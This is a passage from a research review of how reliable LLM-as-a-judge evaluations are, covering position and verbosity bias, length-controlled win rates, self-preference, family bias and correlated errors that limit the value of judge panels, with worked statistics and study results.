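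The other conclusion is that judges should not be tested against a single correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for the same comment but has to choose one. A judge model that also rates both as reasonable may choose the other, and the usual test counts this as an error. They propose asking raters for every verdict they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the model selected by the usual test performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several acceptable verdicts.

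*JudgeProfile* offers evidence that many disagreements between judges come from how they prioritize different qualities. It asked 21 judges which of two answers was better overall and which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or detail. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful. Across the dataset, pairs of judges that preferred different answers still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities.

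People, too, agreed more on individual qualities (92.8% of the time) than on which answer was better (57.6%), in a test of seven raters on 21 disputed cases. When the researchers used labelled examples from each dataset to adjust how much each quality counted, the judges' average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. But when the judges preferred different answers, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, so some apparent differences in taste are disputes about facts.

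Both explanations can hold for the same set of answers, and comparing judges with people in matched pairs helps to separate them. If people agree with one another much more than judges agree with them, as on linguistic acceptability in the Indian-language study, the judges are missing something. A low score is little evidence of a fault in the judge when people agree with one another no more than the judge agrees with them.

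### Testing judges without human labels

If human labels are unreliable, researchers could test judges without them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues for scoring judges on consistency alone. The judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. A full test costs less than $7, compared with an estimated $82,000 for human labels.

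Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs when six different models had written the answers, and on 25% when one model had written all six. Having judges write their criteria once per question, before comparing any answers, reduced these conflicts by 16%, which suggests that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next.

Across 13 judges, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.89 with error rates on RewardBench 2. Some link is expected, because if the true ranking of the answers is coherent, a judge whose preferences contradict one another must have some of them wrong. But RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness, so the correlation doesn't show that consistent judges have better taste.

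The study also reports that people were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones, and cites this as evidence against using human labels as a standard. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the figures include ordinary differences of opinion, which don't show that any one person was inconsistent.

Judges can agree with each other without being neutral. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges agreed closely on the political leaning of answers (kappas of 0.84 to 0.91), but they didn't place a deliberately balanced answer at the center.

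For questions of taste, a judge can fail a consistency test by giving the right verdicts. Suppose a third of readers rank three stories A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of readers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A judge that always predicted the majority's choice would fail a test of whether its choices form a coherent ranking, even though a judge that always chose the longest story would pass.

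## Position and verbosity bias

Swapping the order of two answers shows whether a judge favors the first one, but not whether it favors the longer one. Researchers therefore need different methods to detect and correct for position bias and verbosity bias.

### A model of signal and bias

Position matters most when a judge can barely tell which answer is better. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why. Call the strength of the judge's evidence for the better answer the signal, and its pull towards the first answer the bias. The chance that the judge picks the better answer is

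σ(signal + bias) if the better answer comes first

σ(signal − bias) if it comes second

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), a function that turns any number into a probability. With a bias of 0.5, the model gives these results:

| Signal | Better answer first | Better answer second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| 0.2 | 67% | 43% | 24 points |

The bias is the same in both rows, but the order of the answers matters about five times as much in the second row. The signal depends on the judge as well as the answers, so two solutions to a physics problem may give a strong signal to a judge that can solve the problem and almost none to one that can't.

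In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) fit a similar model to real verdicts, with an extra term for ties. They prove that verdicts in a single order can't separate the signal from the bias, because only their sum affects the result. Two orders are enough to recover both. In the second row of the table, the values of x are 0.7 and −0.3. Half their sum is the signal, 0.2, and half their difference is the bias, 0.5.

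Zhang and colleagues estimated the position bias of three judges on pairs of summaries. By their estimates, when two summaries are equally good and the judge doesn't declare a tie, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picks the second one 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 99%. The estimate for DeepSeek is compatible with no bias. Swapping the summaries changed Haiku's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first both times on only one.

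### Measuring position bias

The most common measure of position bias is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the judge changes its choice when the answers swap places. Another is the net preference, how far the share of verdicts for the first answer differs from 50%. Flips towards the first answer and flips towards the second cancel out in the net preference, so a judge can flip often and still have a net preference of zero. Without ties, the net preference is at most half the flip rate.

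A high flip rate can also come from random variation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from four model families together reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs. If a judge ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability q each time, it would reverse its verdict on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, which is always at least 50%. Gemma's rate of 78.8% corresponds to a q of 88%, so position must have decided many of its verdicts. Qwen's rate of 42.1% could come from position bias, random variation or both.

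Researchers can separate position bias from random variation by also showing the judge the identical prompt again. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, the model qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after the images swapped positions but only 10.5% after an exact repeat. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small judges with random sampling turned off. Repeating the prompt changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

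The software around a judge can also create an apparent position effect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) used a program to run debates between judges, and it recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. Counting those entries as real verdicts would overstate how often the judges chose the first answer.

### Flip rates by task and difficulty

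For *Reliability without Validity*, the largest recent study, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the net preference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and was 8.3 for GPT-5.4. They measured flip rates for 16 of the judges on both MT-Bench and the harder JudgeBench.

Shaik and colleagues compared the same two benchmarks. Yang, Hou and Yang used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs built to mislead judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers how people react to advertising inside a chatbot's answers, which is a matter of preference.

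| Pairs | Judges | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 16, median (Norman) | 9% |
| JudgeBench | 16, median (Norman) | 17% |
| MT-Bench | 4 small models (Shaik) | 17–38% |
| JudgeBench | 4 small models (Shaik) | 32–50% |
| LLMBar | Qwen3-1.7B (Yang) | 32% |
| LLMBar | 4 MiniMax models (Yang) | 12–15% |
| Advertising | 8, average (*LLMAdBench*) | 31% |

The studies used different prompts and treated ties differently, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. In both studies that tested JudgeBench and MT-Bench, flips were more common on JudgeBench, as the model predicts if JudgeBench gives most judges a weaker signal.

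Two strong judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed the opposite pattern, flipping only 0.58 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. This also fits the model, in which the signal depends on what the judge can work out. Both judges matched the JudgeBench answer key about 96% of the time, so those pairs were easy for them, while many MT-Bench pairs contain two answers of similar quality. Llama 3.3 70B matched the key only 66% of the time, and its flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench.

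Among the eight judges that Yang, Hou and Yang tested on LLMBar, the more accurate ones tended to flip less often, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate. But newer judges weren't always steadier. The four successive MiniMax models had nearly the same accuracy and flip rates, and the latest still flipped on 14.7% of pairs.

Judges can also be less accurate and less consistent in less familiar languages. In *BabelJudge* (2026), a judge was 83.5% accurate in Hindi and 66.0% in Swahili, where it kept its choice only 48% of the time when the answers swapped positions. It had little net preference for either position in any language, so its changed choices in Swahili must have favored the first position in some cases and the second in others.

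*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 judges were more consistent when the two candidates differed more in quality. This is weaker direct support for the model than it seems, because the paper measured the difference in quality by the judges' own win rates, with flips counted as ties. A judge that flipped on every pair would give both candidates a win rate of 50%, so the measured difference would be zero however unequal the answers were. Part of the relationship is therefore built into the measure. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) finds that verdicts on repeated prompts also vary most on near-ties, but it tested the effect of swapping the order only on two candidates of clearly different quality.

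### Where the model fails

In the model, each judge has a fixed bias, but measured bias varies from task to task. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always favored the second of two equal summaries in Zhang's study, but its net preference on MT-Bench was only 4.1 points in Norman's study. In Shi's study, Claude 3 Haiku kept its choice when the answers were swapped on 57% of chat pairs, but on only 23% of pairs from a software-development benchmark. GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second answer on the chat pairs and towards the first on the software pairs. A bias measured on one task therefore can't safely be used to correct verdicts on another.

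The evidence on the newest judges is also mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) concludes that position bias has almost disappeared from the language-model judges of 2026 but persists in decision models such as Jev. GPT-6 Astra's flip rate of 0.9% on JudgeBench is consistent with that conclusion. However, GPT-5.4 had a net preference of 8.3 points, though Norman and colleagues had switched off its reasoning. Recent judges also flipped on 12% to 20% of pairs in *CodeHOI*, where the signal may be weaker.

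Grading answers one at a time doesn't entirely remove position bias. The judge still reads a list of possible scores, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favor scores at certain positions in the list. Reordering the list changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### Swapping the order

The remedy that takes the least compute is to randomize which answer comes first. If one model's answer always came first, a bias of 0.5 would give that model 62% of the wins against an equally good rival. Randomizing makes the comparison between the two models fair on average and needs no extra verdicts, but each verdict stays as unreliable as before.

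Judging every pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments and shows which verdicts depend on position. Many researchers then count a pair as a tie if its verdict flips. This stops position from deciding the winner, but it also discards weak evidence. *Who Judges Matters* notes that counting flips as ties pulls real preferences towards zero. Dropping the flipped pairs instead changes the sample, because steadier judges contribute more of the remaining verdicts. In that paper, dropping them roughly tripled the measured tendency of judges to favor particular model families.

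Ties can also produce rankings that look contradictory. Suppose a judge has no randomness and a bias of 0.5, so its verdict flips with the order of the answers whenever the signal is below 0.5. Answer A is better than B by a signal of 0.3, and B is better than C by 0.3. The judge flips on both pairs, so A ties with B and B ties with C. But A is better than C by 0.6, so the judge picks A in both orders.

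*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that most contradictions in its pairwise tests involved ties. It proposes adding the judge's probabilities for each verdict across the two orders and choosing the verdict with the highest total. In the weak-signal example, the better answer gets 67% in one order and 43% in the other, an average of 55%, so it wins. In the illustrative model, this method always selects the better answer, however large the bias, as long as the signal is positive and the probabilities are exact.

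With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the full TrustJudge method reduced the share of answer sets containing a contradiction from 15.2% to 4.4%. It also improved accuracy, but the measure counted every tie as wrong, so breaking ties would have helped even if many of the choices were guesses. The method needs the judge's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

Combining both orders makes most judges only slightly more accurate, if at all. Li and colleagues averaged the two orders for the 18 judges in their tests of Jev. Only Gemini 3 Flash improved by a statistically significant amount, gaining 6.1 points on JudgeBench pairs, where it often changed its verdict when the order was swapped while reporting high confidence.

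Judging only the doubtful pairs twice would take less compute. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from a judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. The classifier distinguished flips from stable verdicts with an AUC between 0.62 and 0.85 on JudgeBench, and it did about as well on MT-Bench without retraining. They haven't tested how many verdicts this would save, and the method works only for models whose internal activity researchers can read.

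### Length and the value of a fuller answer

Swapping the order of two answers can't reveal a length bias, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. Length is also harder to treat as irrelevant than position. A reply about a medicine that lists its side effects is longer than one that doesn't, and may well be better. A preference for longer answers is a bias only if it is stronger than the extra content justifies.

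Researchers can isolate verbosity bias by padding answers with text that adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with 23 answers containing repetitive lists. Yang, Hou and Yang added a fixed, harmless string to answers on LLMBar and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Like position bias, it was smaller in stronger judges but didn't disappear.

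Even padding may change a claim's meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to pad scientific claims without changing what they asserted. The model added phrases such as "as is well known". For 67% of the 46 padded claims, most of the human annotators thought the strength of the claim had changed. After the researchers screened out such phrases, the figure fell to 11%. A judge that reacted to the original padding would therefore not necessarily have been biased.

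Another approach compares the judge's accuracy on two groups of pairs, those where the longer answer is better and those where the shorter one is. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the first accuracy minus the second. A judge that is right on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second has a length bias of 20 percentage points. This method counts choosing the longer answer as correct when that answer is better.

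The same paper studies a related preference for answers that contain more information. The more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of the original pairs, and judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above guessing. Always picking the more informative answer would have scored 68% and then 50%, close to the judges' own results.

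Norman and colleagues report that verbosity bias is now very small. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011. But this measure doesn't separate bias from a justified preference for fuller answers, and the correlations are so low that they are hard to explain. Jianlin Chen and colleagues could predict 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench from surface features such as length and formatting. If length contributed much to those predictions, a judge that agreed with the voters more than 80% of the time should tend to prefer longer answers even without bias. The near-zero correlations may therefore come partly from how Norman and colleagues calculated them.

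Other recent studies still find verbosity bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found it in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. In *BabelJudge*, susceptibility to verbosity was 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi, so a judge that passes a test in one language may fail it in another.

### Controlling for length

Length-controlled win rates, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the AlpacaEval benchmark, estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. The method fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form,

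chance of winning = σ(a + b × difference in length)

where a is the model's advantage at equal length and b is the effect of length. Setting the difference to zero leaves σ(a), the length-controlled win rate. Suppose a model's answers are usually longer than its rival's and it wins 60% of comparisons. If the regression attributes all of this advantage to length, a is zero and the controlled win rate is 50%.

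According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), length control makes win rates harder to manipulate with longer answers and brings them closer to the Chatbot Arena rankings. But the regression has no measure of quality other than the judge's verdicts. If longer answers win because they contain a necessary warning, the estimated length effect includes the value of that warning, and the correction removes it. The length-controlled win rate estimates how the judge would decide if the answers were equally long, which isn't the same as how an unbiased judge would decide. Another method, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length, so it depends less on a regression.

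Developers can also tell the judge to ignore length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge to penalize unnecessary length and disregard the order of the answers, or cutting answers to a fixed length. Cutting an answer may remove the part that made it correct. An instruction to penalize unnecessary length leaves the judge to decide which details are unnecessary, and a judge that doesn't know the subject may penalize the important ones. Earlier results also suggest that instructions have limited effect. On ContextualJudgeBench, for example, telling judges which single criterion to apply helped only slightly.

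### Stable judges that miss the difference

A judge that never flips can still be inaccurate. In the illustrative model, a judge's signal is negative when its evidence favors the worse answer. With a signal of −3 and a bias of 0.5, the judge picks the better answer 8% of the time in one order and 3% in the other, so it rarely flips and is nearly always wrong. A strong preference for length can produce this result when the better answer is shorter.

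Real judges make many stable errors. Shaik's four judges were right on only 60% to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs where swapping the answers didn't change their choice. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time and changed its choice on 32% of pairs when the answers were swapped. If that accuracy is the average over both orders, the judge was right on only about 45% of the pairs where it kept its choice. Taking the majority of five votes raised its accuracy only to 48.2%. Norman and colleagues found that the judge with the largest position bias, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means that repeated verdicts always agree.

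*A Judge Should Know What Changed* measures two properties that a good judge needs. Stability is the share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict. Sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes its verdict. Jianlin Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's score on one does not limit its score on the other. For example, a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would have 100% stability and zero sensitivity.

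Researchers tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go further than their evidence. They used harmless edits, such as changes to formatting or clause order, and meaningful ones, such as removing "may" from "may improve performance in this basin" or extending the claim to all basins. Three people checked which edits made a claim stronger or broader. The judges graded each claim, and the researchers converted the grades into verdicts with a cutoff that kept every judge's stability at 90% or more.

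| Type of edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 5.5% |
| Claim covers more cases | 38.3% |
| Claim is more certain | 26.2% |

On average, the judges correctly ignored 94.5% of harmless edits (stability) but reacted to just 31.9% of meaningful ones (sensitivity). They could tell the two apart to some extent, since they reacted to meaningful edits about six times as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with a sensitivity of 56.1%. The cutoff favored stability, so a different one would have caught more meaningful edits but raised more false alarms. The test included no leading model, and it used small edits to claims rather than swapped answers.

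A benchmark can miss this weakness if its labels follow length or style. RewardBench was meant to control for length by making the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones. Jianlin Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs, so the control had only shifted the advantage from longer answers to shorter ones. RM-Bench presents each pair at three levels of style, which makes style much less useful for predicting the right answer. A program that used only surface features matched 54.7% of RM-Bench's labels, compared with 62.4% of RewardBench's.

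## Self-preference and errors shared between models

A judge may also show self-preference, a tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality warrants. Most work on self-preference has tried to separate this bias from real differences in quality.

### Why a simple count overstates the bias

A judge may pick its own answers over another model's because they are better, so counting how often it does this is not enough to show bias. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and a rival answers 50%, independently of each other. Only the judge's answer is right on 40% of the questions, and only the rival's is right on 10%. A perfect, unbiased grader would therefore pick the judge's answer in four out of five of the pairs where exactly one answer is right.

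When a judge got a question wrong and doesn't know the answer, it may choose more or less at random and so pick its own wrong answer half the time. It might pick another model's wrong answer just as often, so picking its own isn't evidence that authorship matters.

Early studies didn't control for both problems. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested models on news summaries and found that models that were better at recognizing their own text also favored it more, as Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues recount in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). Recognition might cause the preference, but more capable models might also be better at both recognizing their own text and writing summaries.

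### Questions with an answer key

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models, showing each pair in both orders. The tasks were mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+), where an answer key or a test shows which answer is right. A judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate when only that answer is right, and harmful when only the other answer is right.

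Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. On MATH500, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer over another and exactly one of the two was correct, its own was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because Qwen's own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose that its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs and wrong in four, and that it chooses its own answer whenever it is right and 86% of the time when it is wrong. Then 96.5% of its choices in its own favor are legitimate. Weaker models made harmful choices at a lower rate on mathematics and factual questions, but they were wrong more often and so had more chances to make them.

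Judges made fewer harmful choices when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and models trained to reason at length made the fewest. The improvement was smaller on MMLU than on mathematics and code. Similarly, reasoning models had improved least on JudgeBench's knowledge questions.

### Comparison with another model's wrong answer

The 86% figure still doesn't show that Qwen favored itself, since it might have been just as easily taken in by another model's mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior and had the judge compare it with a better answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's that had also lost to the better one. For each question, the difference is

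Δ = chance of voting for its own worse answer − chance of voting for the other model's worse answer

The researchers then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference over N questions is reliably above zero:

t = average of Δ / √(variance of Δ / N)

The table gives some of the results. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests.

| Judge | Questions | Votes for own worse answer (%) | Average Δ (points) |
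|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 48.1 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2 | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% is well below the earlier 86%, perhaps because Roytburg and colleagues averaged voting probabilities instead of counting final verdicts. The two smallest judges in the table voted for their own worse answers about half the time, but they voted for other models' worse answers about as often. On news summaries, which provided the early evidence for self-preference, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less than they favored other models' worse summaries.

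The paper reports that this control removes 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. That figure makes the bias look smaller than it is, because the starting measure counts every vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference, including votes expected by chance. The average also includes judges with a negative Δ, which count as reductions of more than 100%.

Of 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 still show a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answer, while 21 show no preference or the reverse. In those 28, Δ averages about a quarter of the original rate, although selecting only significant results inflates this somewhat. The larger Qwen models and Llama 3.3 70B account for many of the biggest remaining effects.

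A judge might find its own mistake convincing because it would make the same mistake again. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only cases where the other model had given the same wrong answer. The results were similar but less precise, so agreeing with the wrong answer doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Krumdick and colleagues found higher false positive rates when judges graded their own answers to finance questions, and the same control would show how much of that gap depends on who wrote the answer.

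With this control, reasoning before the verdict no longer reliably helped, and it increased self-preference in some Qwen models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. Reasoning may help a judge reject wrong answers whoever wrote them, which would reduce harmful choices without changing how much the judge favors its own answers over other models'.

### Open-ended tasks

Most requests to chatbots have no answer key, so researchers need some other measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdict of three other models, and defines a judge's bias as the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate the three models give them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The three models gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen did not favor itself,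 even though Llama gave them only 50.0%.

The three models agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 pairs. By this measure, larger judges were less biased. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the bias was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

Random guessing could produce the same pattern. If a tiny model's answers deserve to win 5% of the time and it picks between the two answers at random, it chooses its own 50% of the time, an apparent bias of 45 points. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalyzed the AlpacaEval data with their own control, the trend reversed. The average Δ was −0.2 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 9.2 for the 14B model and 11.9 for the 32B model.

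Jinming Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of about equal quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 requests on a ten-point scale, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points. They showed each judge the pairs in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

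Eight judges significantly favored their own answers, and nine favored those of other models. LongCat-Flash chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored other models' answers, with a bias of −22.9 points. Having judges compare answers on five separate qualities and taking the majority verdict reduced the bias of the most affected judges by 31.5% on average. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, so some of the pairs treated as equal were probably unequal, and a judge that rejected its own answer may have been right.

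A more direct method is to hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, collected answers from eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. The bias is

average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

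All eight judges favored their own answers. On average, an answer ranked 1.22 places higher when the model that wrote it was the judge, which raised its win rate against the seven other answers by about 17 percentage points. The effect persisted without the rubric. It was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

Differences in the judges' standards can produce this result, but differences in quality between answers can't, because all the judges rank the same answers. For example, a model that gives weight to side effects will mention them in its own answers and rank other answers higher if they do too. Without an answer key, there is no way to know whether the model that wrote an answer or the other seven judges ranked it more accurately.

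### Names, wording and content

Judges can favor their own answers without being told which model wrote them. When Ansari and colleagues showed which model had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.094 places. But labels can also have their own effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using a task that removes writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as descriptions of characters or events, from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

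Without labels, Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and other models' selections 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Self-preference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

The researchers then labeled selections as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points compared with the other label, whether or not it was true, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. Hiding authorship therefore removes one source of bias, but the results from medicine show that others remain.

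Wording may be another source of bias. When Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in the same style, their measure of bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. Neither model had yet been trained to follow instructions.

### Models of the same family

Excluding a model from judging its own answers may not prevent bias if other models from its family remain as judges. *Who Judges Matters* tested four model families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, with 9,312 judgments in which no judge graded its own answers. A simple measure of family bias, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mostly reflected how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95. It made Qwen seem strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi unbiased.

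The paper then held the candidate family fixed and compared the judges:

| Candidate family | Support from same-family judge (%) | Average support from other judges (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

Yi's judge gave Yi's answers only average support, but still more than the other judges did. This preference didn't shrink when the researchers used human verdicts to control for quality, although two human annotators agreed on only 66.5% of pairs.

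Judges may prefer answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment in a text, and the judges assigned fragments in same-family answers about twice the probability of those in other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a third factor could lead a judge both to assign a text high probability and to rate it highly.

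### Shared errors

A judge can also favor a model whose text it doesn't recognize, just because both make the same mistakes. In the earlier formula for shared errors, r measures this overlap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by how often they give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Like Cohen's kappa, the measure corrects for expected agreement, in this case how often independent models would agree if they were as accurate as the ones being compared.

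For example, if two models each get 60% of four-option questions right and their answers are independent, they would both be right on 36% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 5% (0.4 × 0.4 / 3), for a total agreement of 41%. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.32. The full measure uses the probabilities that models give each option, not just their final choices.

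Nine judge models graded free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions without reference answers. The models being graded also answered the questions as multiple choice, which provided a separate measure of accuracy and similarity between models. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%.

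All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65 with the models' accuracy held fixed. Goel and colleagues note that this doesn't show that similarity causes the higher scores. To show that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Choosing a judge from another developer helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the model it judges, and mistakes seem to become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found that models from different developers were more similar in the more accurate groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This agreement was higher among more accurate models and among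 models with the same developer or underlying design.

Even very different kinds of judges can share errors, as the decision model Jev and the language-model judges did on rubric checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same pattern with a decision model from a second company. The judges may share errors because they all read requirements too literally, give top marks too rarely, or were trained on similar data.

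### Why a panel can't outvote a common blind spot

Researchers often combine several judges by majority vote, hoping that their errors will cancel out. Suppose each judge on a panel is right 80% of the time. Their errors might all be independent, or a shared misconception might make them all wrong on the same 15% of questions, with only their remaining errors independent.

| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared blind spot |
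|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 9 | 98% | 85% |

The second panel can never exceed 85%, however many judges join it. Its judges also all agree on the questions in the blind spot, so the wrong answers look like the most certain ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine judges from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the standard was the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

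effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although researchers need trusted labels to know which judge is best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Ambiguous items explain only a little of the dependence between the judges' errors. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

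The judges' errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than between families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy barely improved the results.

Newer judges make fewer errors, but they are more likely to make the same ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs, with an average error correlation of 0.56. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. A panel of 11 judges that mixed leading models with weaker open-weight ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges. The weaker judges made different mistakes,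 but many more of them. On a second dataset, where the leading judges had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

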